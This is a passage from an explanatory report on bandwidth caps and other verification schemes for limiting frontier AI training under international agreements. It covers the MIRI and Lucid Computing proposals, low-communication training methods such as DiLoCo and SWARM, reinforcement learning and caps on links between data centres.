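| MIRI | 2 A100s | 8 Mb/s (1 MB/s) | 4 Mb/s | Text and images, peaks of 700 KB/s | 9 days |
| Lucid Computing | 72 Blackwell chips | 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | 14 Mb/s | Text and images, 30–60 MB/s | 1.8 hours |

MIRI's cap is much closer per chip to Lucid's than to the 2024 proposal's. MIRI placed its 1 MB/s cap between two small servers, each with two A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. The same cap on a group of 72 chips would allow only 0.1 Mb/s per chip.

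The traffic that each cap allows for accounts for the whole difference between 1 Mb/s and 1 Gb/s. Lucid's rack reads 11 times as many tokens per second as the pod in Scher and Thiergart's example. Lucid also counts four bytes per token instead of 17 bits, which brings text traffic to 1.8 MB/s. Overhead triples this, and a heavy load of images raises it about elevenfold again, to as much as 60 MB/s. Finally, Lucid sets the cap at twice the result, a slightly larger margin than in the 2024 example. Multiplied together, these steps give the factor of 1,000:

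11 × 1.9 × 3 × 11 × 1.4 ≈ 1,000

Images take up much of this allowance. Lucid notes that the slowdown factor is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap of 10 Gb/s would reduce every slowdown in its analysis tenfold. A cap for text alone, set at twice the estimated traffic, would be about 12 MB/s, or 100 Mb/s, and would make training about ten times slower than under the proposed cap. Lucid also applies the same 1 Gb/s cap to outgoing data, although it estimates that no more than about 10 MB/s would leave a pod. An outgoing cap of twice that amount would be about six times stricter.

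MIRI chose its cap of 1 MB/s partly by eye, from graphs of the traffic between two servers in its experiments. Ordinary training runs sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, thousands of times as much as image generation at its peak. The researchers say that the threshold is specific to their models and cluster, and that a reliable way to calculate limits would make the scheme much easier to adopt. They estimate 1.4 MB/s of text for 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, so a pod of that size would need a higher cap.

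MIRI would leave the final level to negotiation. The verifier starts from a default of 1–10 Mb/s, and an operator that can show its inference needs more may ask for a higher threshold. A steady flow under the 1 MB/s limit could still set off the volume alert, because the alert's threshold of 2 GB per hour averages about 560 KB/s. Image generation would set it off if it stayed at its peak of 700 KB/s for an hour.

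The caps also have very different effects on the training run that Scher and Thiergart set out to block, which needs 13.1 MB/s per pod. Their own cap slows it by a factor of 105, and a cap of 1 MB/s around the same pod would slow it by a factor of 13. Lucid's cap would not slow it at all, because 125 MB/s (1,000 Mb/s) is almost ten times what the run needs. Scher and Thiergart warn that even 500 Mb/s, half of Lucid's cap, could let a pod take part in distributed training.

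Lucid can accept this because its design targets only models larger than those the pods are sized to serve. It leaves smaller models to a later stage, in which a verifier reruns some of the work and compares the results. For the larger models, Lucid relies on each pod's limited memory and on a router that sends every incoming request to a random pod. Pods cannot contact each other directly.

Random routing hinders pipeline parallelism, because each intermediate result is useful only to the pods that hold the next part of the model. In Lucid's example, any given part is held by between one in 16 and one in 36 pods. A result would have to be sent 16 to 36 times on average to reach a suitable pod, and every failed attempt would use some of the capped bandwidth.

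The router provides much of the protection. For a model with 60 trillion weights, Lucid calculates that the cap alone would slow pipeline training by a factor of 90 to 220, or as little as 25 if developers compressed the activations. Random routing raises the lowest of these estimates to about 370, which Lucid rounds down to 350 in its headline figure. Without the router, a 1 Gb/s cap could fall well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted.

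The routing works only if the operator cannot choose which pods sit behind which router. Lucid therefore wants an auditor to control the random assignment of pods to routers and reshuffle it periodically. Slow loading helps here because a pod in a forbidden run would hold 14 to 30 TB of the model's weights and the records needed to train them, which would take about 30 to 70 hours to move through the cap after a reshuffle.

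## Training methods that send less data

Scher and Thiergart list advances in distributed training among the core difficulties in checking compliance with an AI agreement. Their 1 Mb/s cap already accounts for training methods that send 10,000 times less data, but the 10,000 figure was a rough guess. Published experiments give a better idea of how much developers can reduce traffic, with what size of model, and with how much loss of quality. Most of the researchers wanted to combine chips in distant places, let volunteers contribute, or keep a very large run going when some chips fail, and were not thinking about caps.

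### Many local steps, then one exchange

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a form of data parallelism in which each group of chips trains alone for many steps between exchanges. All groups start from the same weights, and each takes perhaps 500 steps on its own share of the text. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result has one number per weight, so it is as large as a single gradient, but it sums up 500 steps of training. The groups average these differences and use the average to update the shared weights:

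new shared weights = old shared weights − step size × average difference

The update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds (momentum), which worked best in tests. Every group then copies the new shared weights and begins the next round. With one exchange every 500 steps, the groups send 500 times less data than they would by exchanging after every step.

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested the method at Google DeepMind on models of up to 400 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. Their main comparison used a model of 150 million weights and eight groups. Perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, was 15.02 with DiLoCo and 15.30 with ordinary data parallelism using the same amount of computation. Waiting longer between exchanges made the model somewhat worse, with perplexity 2.9 per cent higher at 1,000 steps between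 exchanges than at 50.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, extended the tests to models of 10 billion weights. They used 30 steps between exchanges in their main experiments and report that total traffic fell more than a hundredfold. Quality depended on how many groups took part, and it improved relative to ordinary training as models grew. With eight groups, the prediction error was 3.9 per cent higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million weights, but only 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion. For comparison, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion weights, with proportionally more text, lowered the error by 5.4 per cent. With only two groups, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion weights and above.

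These tests used at most eight groups, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 128. The 2023 experiments went up to 64 groups without a marked loss of quality, but only with a very small model. It is therefore unclear how much quality a large model would lose if it were trained across a hundred or more pods.

### Smaller exchanges in the background

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but each exchange is still a burst as large as the whole model, and the chips wait until it is over. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. The groups of chips exchange a few layers at a time, in rotation, which lowers the peak bandwidth. They keep training while the data is in transit, and they send each number in 4 bits instead of 32.

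When a model of 1 billion weights was trained on 250 billion tokens of text, ordinary data parallelism exchanged 4,418 TB of data and the new method exchanged 11 TB, about 400 times less. Both reached the same prediction error. The new method's peak traffic was an eighth of what sending the whole model at once would need. The largest model in these tests had 4 billion weights, and the main runs used only two groups.

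The paper also estimates that the 250-billion-token run would take 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth. Over a link of 1 Gb/s, the level at which Lucid Computing would cap a pod, it would take 1,097 hours with ordinary data parallelism but 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo. In simulations of models with up to 100 billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gb/s. The required speed hardly rose with model size, because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time to send data. A cap of 1 Gb/s is therefore a weak barrier to this kind of training, provided that each group can hold the whole model.

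Groups can also leave out most of the numbers. SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, compared with 32 bits for every number in an uncompressed exchange:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

In a technique called error feedback, each group stores what it left out and adds it to the next round's differences, so it eventually sends small changes that persist.

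### The largest runs over the internet

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. In March 2026 they described the run as the largest collaborative one of its kind to date. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes (30 steps), then exchanged results for an average of 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained using DiLoCo in 2024, had spent 8.3 minutes exchanging results for every 38 minutes of training.

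The resulting model performs about as well as older models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters. In the table below, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions with four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short description.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Trained over | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
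| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One cluster | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One cluster | 65.6% | 84.3% |

This comparison is loose because the models were trained on different text, and both cluster-trained models used more of it. Llama 2 also dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is around 1/2,000 of the 10^27 operations in the run whose costs Lucid estimated.

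The traffic savings are still below what Scher and Thiergart allowed for. They start from 16-bit gradients, and against that baseline SparseLoCo's compression is a factor of 73 rather than 146. With 30 steps between exchanges, each participant sends about 2,200 times less than it would with full gradients at every step. Their allowance was 10,000. Incoming traffic falls much less, because each participant downloads the updates of up to 19 others at about 2 GB each. The saving in that direction is little more than a hundredfold. (At 500 Mb/s, which Lidin and colleagues give as the limit for downloads, those updates would take ten minutes. That is hard to square with an average exchange of 70 seconds, so the links may have been faster than stated.)

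Large companies are also working on such methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a version in which groups of chips don't wait for each other. A central program collects results from whichever groups are ready, and a group that breaks down rejoins later. The team simulated the failures expected with 2.4 million chips. A single tightly coupled run did useful work 40 per cent of the time, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. With 16 independent groups, the share rose to 86 per cent and the models were of comparable quality. Because of this gain in reliability, developers will probably keep improving low-communication training whether or not anyone proposes a bandwidth cap.

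### Splitting the model into stages

Max Ryabinin and colleagues introduced SWARM, a form of pipeline parallelism for unreliable machines on slow connections, in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023). It splits the model into stages and gives each stage to several machines, so no machine has to hold the whole model. A machine that finishes its part sends the activations to a randomly chosen machine that holds the next stage. If one machine drops out, the others route around it.

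They trained a model with 1 billion weights over links slower than 200 Mb/s, sending activations with 8 bits per number. The model used the same weights in several layers, and without this sharing it would have had about 13 billion. It learned about as well as in ordinary training. The paper also gives another reason pipelines suit large models. Doubling the length of the activation lists doubles the traffic per token but roughly quadruples the calculation per layer, so the chips do more computing for every byte they send.

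Later runs have used larger models without shared weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public pipeline run from 2025 with 7.5 billion weights. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights that Pluralis Research trained on 500 billion tokens in May and June 2026. The model had seven stages. Volunteers supplied 330 machines over the 40-day run, at most about 60 at a time, and these worked on the five middle stages alongside some of the company's own machines.

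Without compression, one passage of 4,096 tokens would send 671 megabits between stages, which takes over three seconds at 200 Mb/s, the minimum speed for participants. Pluralis cut this a hundredfold by restricting the layers to activations that follow a small set of shared patterns, so about 50 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct the usual 5,120 exactly. The drawback is a more restricted model, with 8.6 billion adjustable weights instead of the roughly 12 billion that the same design would otherwise have. To stay synchronised, machines with the same stage averaged a random 5 per cent of their weights every 20 steps, which takes 1/400 of the traffic of averaging all the weights after every step.

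For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63 per cent as much text as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. Its prediction error was slightly higher than that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster, which stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The reference run used the same compression, so the comparison shows the effect of slow and unreliable machines but not of compressing the activations.

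### Groups that cannot hold the training state

The main argument that bandwidth limits still work against these methods is that the methods need a lot of memory. DiLoCo and its successors reduce traffic between groups, but they assume that each group can hold a complete copy of the model and everything else needed to train it. Senghaas (2025) points out that this restricts participation to powerful hardware when the model is large. The 2026 version, in which groups no longer wait for each other, makes the same assumption. DiLoCo needs more memory than ordinary data parallelism, because each group also stores the last shared weights and the momentum of the shared update. Douillard and colleagues put the total at five-thirds as much, although most of the extra can be kept in slower memory outside the AI chips.

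Covenant-72B met this requirement. Its 72 billion weights need 0.6 to 1.2 TB of memory at the 8 to 16 bytes per weight that Lucid assumes for training, and eight B200s have about 1.5 TB. But a single copy of Lucid's example model, which has 60 trillion weights and is ten times the size of present frontier models, would fill the chip memory of 36 to 71 pods.

If one copy of the model has to span dozens of pods, those pods must exchange data at every step just to run it. DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between complete copies, which is then the smaller part of the total. Lucid concludes that the pods of one copy would have to work as a pipeline across the capped links, which leads to the same calculation as for SWARM.

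This argument depends on the size of the pod. Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 H100s has about 10 TB of memory. The training state of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 6.5 TB at 16 bytes per weight, so it would fit in one pod. Each of Meta's groups held a full copy. Scher and Thiergart's design therefore has to rely on the bandwidth cap alone to stop DiLoCo-style training of such a model.

### Lucid's estimate for a model ten times larger

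Lucid estimates that its cap of 1 Gb/s would slow ordinary training methods by a factor of 1,000 or more. One common method stores each weight only once across the whole group of chips and sends it to the other chips when they need it. Every pod would then have to receive about 120 TB per step, which would take 11 days, compared with 9.3 seconds of computing. If the pods instead formed a pipeline and exchanged gradients after every step, the gradients alone would take more than seven hours per step, a slowdown factor of about 2,900.

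For DiLoCo and SWARM, it uses a formula for pipeline training through a random router:

slowdown factor ≥ T × 2(S − 1) × b ÷ (f × B)

| Symbol | Meaning | Lucid's value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Tokens per second that one pod could train on without a cap | 12,000 |
| S | Number of stages in the pipeline | 16 or 36 |
| b | Data per token at each boundary between stages | 32 KB, or 8 KB with fourfold compression |
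| f | Share of pods that hold any given stage | 1/16 or 1/36 |
| B | The cap on incoming data | 125 MB/s |

Each token crosses S − 1 boundaries going forward, and the corrections cross them again going back. The top of the fraction is therefore the data that an average pod would need to receive per second to train at full speed. The bottom is the part of the cap that carries useful data, since a pod can use only the results meant for its own stage, but the router sends it results for any stage at random.

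The lower values of S and the higher values of f apply if the operator also uses the slower memory attached to the rack's ordinary processors, which brings the total memory to 30.5 TB. With that memory and fourfold compression, a pod would need to receive 12,000 × 30 × 8.2 KB, or about 2.95 GB, per second. The cap allows 125 MB/s, of which only a sixteenth, 7.8 MB/s, would be useful. The required rate is a little under 380 times the useful rate, close to the ratio of 370 behind Lucid's headline figure of at least about 350.

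| Memory used for training | Stages | Slowdown without compression | Slowdown with fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip memory only (13.5 TB) | 36 | 7,800 | 1,960 |
| Chip memory and slower memory (30.5 TB) | 16 | 1,500 | 370 |

Several of the formula's assumptions make training look easier for a party breaking the rules than it would be. They are that no chip fails or waits for another, that computing and sending data overlap perfectly, and that coordinating the run outside the pods adds no overhead.

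Doubling the cap would halve every slowdown in the table. The slowdown is proportional to the data sent per token, which depends on compression and on the length of the activation lists. It also depends on the size of the model, because a larger training state needs more memory and so must be split into more stages. More stages add boundaries to cross and leave fewer pods that can use any one result. Because of these two effects, the slowdown in the table rises about fivefold when the number of stages slightly more than doubles, from 16 to 36. Smaller models need fewer stages and slow down less, and Lucid recommends redoing the calculation for a model only twice the size of the present frontier.

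### What the random router adds

SWARM also chooses the next machine at random, but only among machines that hold the right stage. Lucid's router would choose among all the pods behind it, at least 100, whatever they hold. Answers go straight back to whoever sent the request, so results would be easy to collect but hard to get to the right pod. Lucid gives what it calls a heuristic argument that sending copies to many pods at once, or passing results from pod to pod, would use at least as much of the capped bandwidth as trying again.

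Pluralis-8B shows that a real pipeline can depend on controlling the route each batch takes. Separate programs decided which machine received each batch, and the corrections had to return to the machine that had processed the batch on the way forward. Avraham and colleagues found that training slowed when another machine with the same stage handled the corrections, because its weights had drifted slightly from the first machine's. A random router would remove this control over the route. The formula treats all pods with the same stage as interchangeable, so in this respect it may understate the slowdown.

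Lucid expects random routing to reduce performance for legitimate users when the data centre is busy, since a request may land on an overloaded pod. It suggests letting an overloaded pod drop out of the rotation for a few seconds. Only a limited number could do so at once, because otherwise an operator could use the exception to steer traffic.

### How firm the estimate is

Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the result. According to the appendix, Claude's Deep Research, an AI research tool, produced the analysis. When the design was published, nobody had built it or had testers try to defeat it, though the company planned a trial version for the following months. Lucid describes its figures as engineering estimates, not proofs.

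The figure of 350 is a lower bound only under the stated assumptions, and the appendix gives lower figures under others. The slowdown would be about 140 if developers could compress activations eightfold without losing quality and also build a 60-trillion-weight model with unusually short activation lists. The lowest figure, about 25, applies if the operator can also defeat the random routing, and Lucid considers this the most important risk. Inspectors can guard against this and against undeclared storage, which could let a pod hold a larger part of the model.

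Inspectors cannot prevent new training methods, and some of the evidence behind the estimate is already out of date. Lucid describes strong compression of activations as unproven for training a frontier model from scratch, and cites results from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on models with at most 1.5 billion weights. But Pluralis-8B was trained from scratch with hundredfold compression throughout. That model was about 7,000 times smaller than the one in the estimate, and the method requires a specially designed model, so the result does not settle whether such compression would work at the frontier. It does make compression the formula's least secure assumption. Lucid also puts the largest public DiLoCo-style runs at about 10 billion weights, but Covenant-72B is seven times larger. This matters less for the memory argument, because a model of 60 trillion weights is still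 more than 800 times the size of Covenant-72B.

Lucid also lists the risk that developers might combine many models, each small enough for one pod, into a system as capable as a single large model. Lucid knows of no published method that achieves this, but recommends watching for one.

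## Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and small models

The slowdown factors in the published proposals apply to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions, write software or solve problems in several steps. Reinforcement learning is now the largest part of post-training and consists mostly of inference, which a bandwidth cap is designed to allow. Fine-tuning and training small models pose a related problem because both can happen inside a single pod.

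### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Suppose the task is to write a program that passes a set of automatic tests. The model first tries the task several times. Each attempt, or rollout, is ordinary inference, in which the model reads the task, writes text, and may use tools and read what they return. Next, a program runs the tests and scores each attempt. Where no automatic test exists, a second language model often grades the attempts, which requires more inference. Finally, the chips compute a gradient and use it to update the model, making the text of good attempts more likely and the text of bad ones less likely. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts.

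DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a method called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task:

value of an attempt = its score − average score for the task

If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives each pass a value of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. (GRPO also rescales these values by how widely the scores vary.) If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero, so the model learns nothing from that task even though the chips have run inference for all eight attempts.

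Attempts can be very long. Among a million attempts from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with seven minutes and one turn for a question in mathematics or science (Lambert 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). Lambert thinks attempts of an hour or more probably run to millions of tokens, but a million tokens take up only about 2 MB, a tiny fraction of a gradient.

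Writing a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so inference does not dominate the operation count. But the chips write each attempt one token at a time, which leaves much of their computing power idle. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips can write about 100,000 tokens per second with a model of 6 trillion weights. At the training speed Lucid assumes, the same number of chips could train on about 120,000 tokens per second. Writing and training would therefore take similar amounts of time if the model trained once on everything it wrote.

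Several other factors increase inference's share of the work. Graders have to read the attempts, long histories slow down text generation, and some tasks lead to no update of the model. Developers may also run monitors that read a model's reasoning. According to Lambert, OpenAI said these add about 20 per cent to the cost of the inference they monitor. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes in its cost estimates that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, because so much of it is inference.

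### Its share of frontier computing

Lambert reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing.

| Use | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |
| Everything else, such as serving customers | 28% | 38% |

Excluding the last row, post-training grew from 7 to 89 per cent of the training total. Anthropic's accounts loosely fit this picture. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development, with less than a third going to serve customers. Those figures do not separate pre-training from reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by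 the marketing firm Digital Applied, describes the same shift at a smaller company. It reports that the coding-tool maker Cursor disclosed using more computing on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the underlying model.

A developer can make a lot of progress this way without a new pre-training run. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so post-training alone accounted for 18 months of improvement. A limit on pre-training would not have affected that improvement. It would still block one route to better models, because OpenAI has now fixed its problems with pre-training, according to SemiAnalysis, and can again use it to make progress.

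Other ways of limiting AI development have the same gap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text after pre-training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Rules based on the total number of operations at least count both stages, but Epoch AI notes that the two stages add different amounts of capability for the same amount of computing.

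### How far a cap slows reinforcement learning

A cap does hinder the update step. If a model is too large to train in one pod, the chips still have to exchange gradients across the capped links. The pods that make the attempts also need updated copies of the weights as training goes on, and each copy could take from hours to months to arrive, depending on the cap.

Nobody has measured how much these delays would matter in practice. In its 2026 list of drawbacks, MIRI says that the difference in traffic between training and inference holds mainly for pre-training in which all the weights change. MIRI describes reinforcement learning as a large amount of inference with a small amount of traditional training, and warns that a cap may not work against it. The researchers did not test this, and want future work to test whether reinforcement learning under a cap could produce significant gains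 in capability. Measuring traffic volume does not help much here because, as MIRI also notes, a cap does not distinguish inference with one model from inference with another.

Scher and Thiergart raised a similar possibility in 2024, before reinforcement learning took up much of the leading companies' computing. They wrote that most of the cost of training could one day come from producing high-quality synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Updating the weights would then be a small part of the total, and a cap would not prevent the rest. They also expected that agreements might eventually have to cover inference or post-training. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is roughly right, frontier computing moved a long way in that direction within two years.

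### Fine-tuning a small part of the weights

Fine-tuning usually takes much less data than pre-training, but a bandwidth cap can still constrain it even when the run is short. The training runs in MIRI's experiments were fine-tuning runs, and they were clearly distinguishable from inference. One adjusted all the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama model for 400 steps.

The traffic falls if most of the weights stay fixed. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer leaves the original tables of weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. A table of 16,384 by 16,384 has 268 million weights. LoRA might add one table of 16,384 by 16 and another of 16 by 16,384, whose product is a correction of the same shape as the original. The two added tables have 524,288 weights in total, so the gradient shrinks to 0.2 per cent of its former size.

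Memory needs fall too, because fixed weights need no gradients or records of earlier corrections. A pod with enough memory to run a model may therefore have enough to fine-tune it this way, without sending any gradients outside the pod.

LoRA adapts an existing model, and MIRI leaves open whether similar methods could pre-train a strong new one. Lucid states that its slowdown figures do not cover fine-tuning. Its design would still inconvenience developers who fine-tune openly, because each pod may exchange only requests and answers with the outside. Lucid expects this restriction to disrupt fine-tuning much more than ordinary use.

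### Training a whole model inside one pod

The cap does not restrict training of any model small enough to train inside one pod. MIRI lists this as a drawback, while Scher and Thiergart see an advantage, because a well-chosen cap places little burden on people who train smaller models. Lucid's design targets only larger models, and Lucid makes no claim about reinforcement learning within a pod.

Computing speed limits what one pod can do. At the speed Lucid assumes, a single pod could do all the computing behind Covenant-72B in under three weeks:

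4.8 × 10^23 operations ÷ 2.9 × 10^17 operations per second = 1.7 million seconds, or 19 days

A run of 10^26 operations would take the same pod 11 years.

Recent frontier models are not always far above that size. In a forum note, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and many of them considerably less. The company confirmed that this includes post-training. A run of 10^26 operations is a tenth the size of the one whose cost Lucid estimated. backslashN considers this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. According to a reply on the same page, the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, but the strongest may have used more.

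Small runs can also lead to better training methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much computing each had taken to develop. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, the computing required doubled every year. Barnett still concluded that limits on computing alone were unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically. Scher and Thiergart warn that such progress could reduce the computing needed to reach dangerous capabilities, which would weaken a cap aimed only at the largest runs.

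### Recomputing outputs, wiping memory and accounting for work

The 2026 post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that limiting communication alone might hardly slow training that relies on reinforcement learning. Its author, who had looked into the question for about a week, would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if verifiers added at least one of three stronger checks.

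One check is to recompute outputs. The operator declares which model is running, and devices on the cables record what goes into and out of each server. The verifier then picks some of these exchanges at random and reruns their inputs through the declared model. If the outputs match, they came from that model, not from an undeclared one or from hidden data on the server. The match is never perfect, because chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation. Current prototypes leave about 1 per cent of outgoing traffic unexplained, and the proposed target is less than 0.01 per cent.

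A verifier could also wipe the chips' memory every few minutes by making the chips fill it with random-looking data, computed from a starting number that the verifier knows. The verifier then asks randomly chosen chips for parts of the data. Because the data takes time to compute, a chip can answer quickly only if it has stored it. Afterwards, the operator reloads an approved model. To rule out a hidden model of 1 GB among 100 chips with 192 GB each, the data must fill all but 0.005 per cent of their combined memory. The author thought this might be impractical, since a verifier may not know about all the memory in a developer's hardware.

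A third option, which the post calls proof of work or proof of memory, is to account for nearly everything the chips do. After checking a sample of outputs, the verifier estimates how much computing or memory the declared requests needed and compares this with the servers' capacity. The author wants declared inference to account for more than 95 per cent of that capacity. Scher and Thiergart describe a broader version called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of all work on its chips. The verifier checks the entries and confirms that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

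The author estimates that any one of the three would probably delay training by at least a year, though perhaps not if AI systems were already speeding up AI research. When the post appeared, the author knew of no prototype that met these standards. According to a later, more optimistic note in the post, developing such checks at short notice looks feasible, and recomputing outputs and accounting for memory are probably workable.

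Lucid already plans recomputation as a second phase, after its cap and router are in place, but lists considerable drawbacks. Developers may have to redesign their models and software to make results repeatable, and someone has to pay for extra chips to rerun the work. The verifier also needs access to the weights or to users' unencrypted data, which a bandwidth cap avoids. Scher and Thiergart would rerun the work in a data centre that both sides trust. They think building one could take years of collaboration, because each side would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the chips. The 2026 post also calls sharing weights with a rival a big drawback, and points to research on splitting a model into a small private part and a larger part that is useless without it.

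## Limits on links between data centres

Most published proposals cap the bandwidth into and out of small groups of chips inside a data centre. A cap could instead apply to the whole site, limiting only its traffic with other sites or the internet while the chips inside exchange data freely. A verifier would then have far fewer links to check. But such a cap affects only training that spans several sites, so its value depends on how much companies need to train that way.

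### Training across several sites

Google was already doing this with its first Gemini models. DCD's *Training Google's Gemini* quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Gemini Ultra, the largest of them, "was trained across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". He did not say how many sites Google used. Google had trained an earlier model, PaLM 2, in a single facility.

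Sites that work together may be close or far apart. A paper quoted in *Multicluster training* describes large training jobs as filling most of one data centre, or several on the same electricity grid. Microsoft now plans for much longer distances. In October 2025 it opened a data centre in Atlanta and connected it to a similar one in Wisconsin. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says land and power were easier to find in separate places. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says there that the infrastructure needed to train new models is "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". He also says that developers need to be able to train across regions, and that nobody had really met this problem before because nobody had reached Microsoft's scale. This claim is compatible with Kurian's statement if Gemini Ultra's sites were close together.

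Google gives the same reason for spreading out. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) points out that electrical power is much harder to move than data. Google therefore builds data centres where it can get power and uses its network to share AI work among them. Traffic on its long-distance network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025, though this includes traffic unrelated to AI.

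Neither company gives the speed of the links between its own sites. The best public figure is Meta's 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. But Koley and Singh give a speed for Virgo, the network that joins Google's AI chips within a campus. It can connect 134,000 chips and carry up to 47 petabits per second between one half and the other. Virgo can also extend across several data centres, and Google's software can then treat up to a million chips as one cluster. An agreement that capped links "between data centres" would have to specify whether it meant buildings, campuses or regions, because a company can run several buildings as one machine.

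Training across sites doesn't always need links this fast. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. Even the lower of Meta's figures is about three million times higher. Existing internet connections between data centres can reach 2 to 5 Gb/s, so Google did not need to build new links. The run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation methods. However, the model is small by frontier standards and would easily fit within one site.

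### What a cap around a whole site would stop

A cap at the site boundary would mainly obstruct training runs that treat distant sites as a single machine. It would not affect a run that fits inside one site, and the newest sites are large enough for very big runs. Microsoft designed its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites to hold hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips each. At the training speed Lucid Computing assumes for a rack of 72 such chips, 100,000 of them would perform:

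100,000 ÷ 72 × 2.9 × 10^17 = 4.0 × 10^20 operations per second

A training run of 10^27 operations would then take 29 days, and no data exchanged between chips would cross the boundary. Anthropic says most of its frontier models have used at most a tenth as many operations.

The run would need little data from outside the site either. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 17 bits per token, this is 33 TB of text, which a 1 Gb/s link could deliver in three days. A site cap could therefore limit the very largest runs to the chips and power of a single site, but it could not prevent frontier training altogether.

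Low-communication training weakens even this effect. A cap around a single rack is effective in large part because the rack's memory is limited, but a whole site has plenty. Training Lucid's example model with 60 trillion weights takes the chip memory of 36 to 71 racks, and a site with 100,000 chips has about 1,400 racks. Each site could therefore hold complete copies of the model, and the sites could use a method such as DiLoCo to exchange results only occasionally.

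A site cap also has to be looser, because it must let through the traffic of all the site's users. Lucid estimates that a rack running at full speed takes in 5 to 6 MB/s of text, including overhead. For 1,400 racks, that is about 60 Gb/s. Training traffic doesn't grow with the number of chips if each site combines its own chips' results before sending them, because the exchange between sites is then about as large as the model. The gap between training and inference traffic is therefore much narrower for a site than for a pod.

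| Type of traffic | Bandwidth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training across eight data centres (Google simulation) | 198 Gb/s |
| Text inference at full speed, 1,400 racks (from Lucid's estimate per rack) | About 60 Gb/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo across eight data centres (Google simulation) | 0.84 Gb/s |

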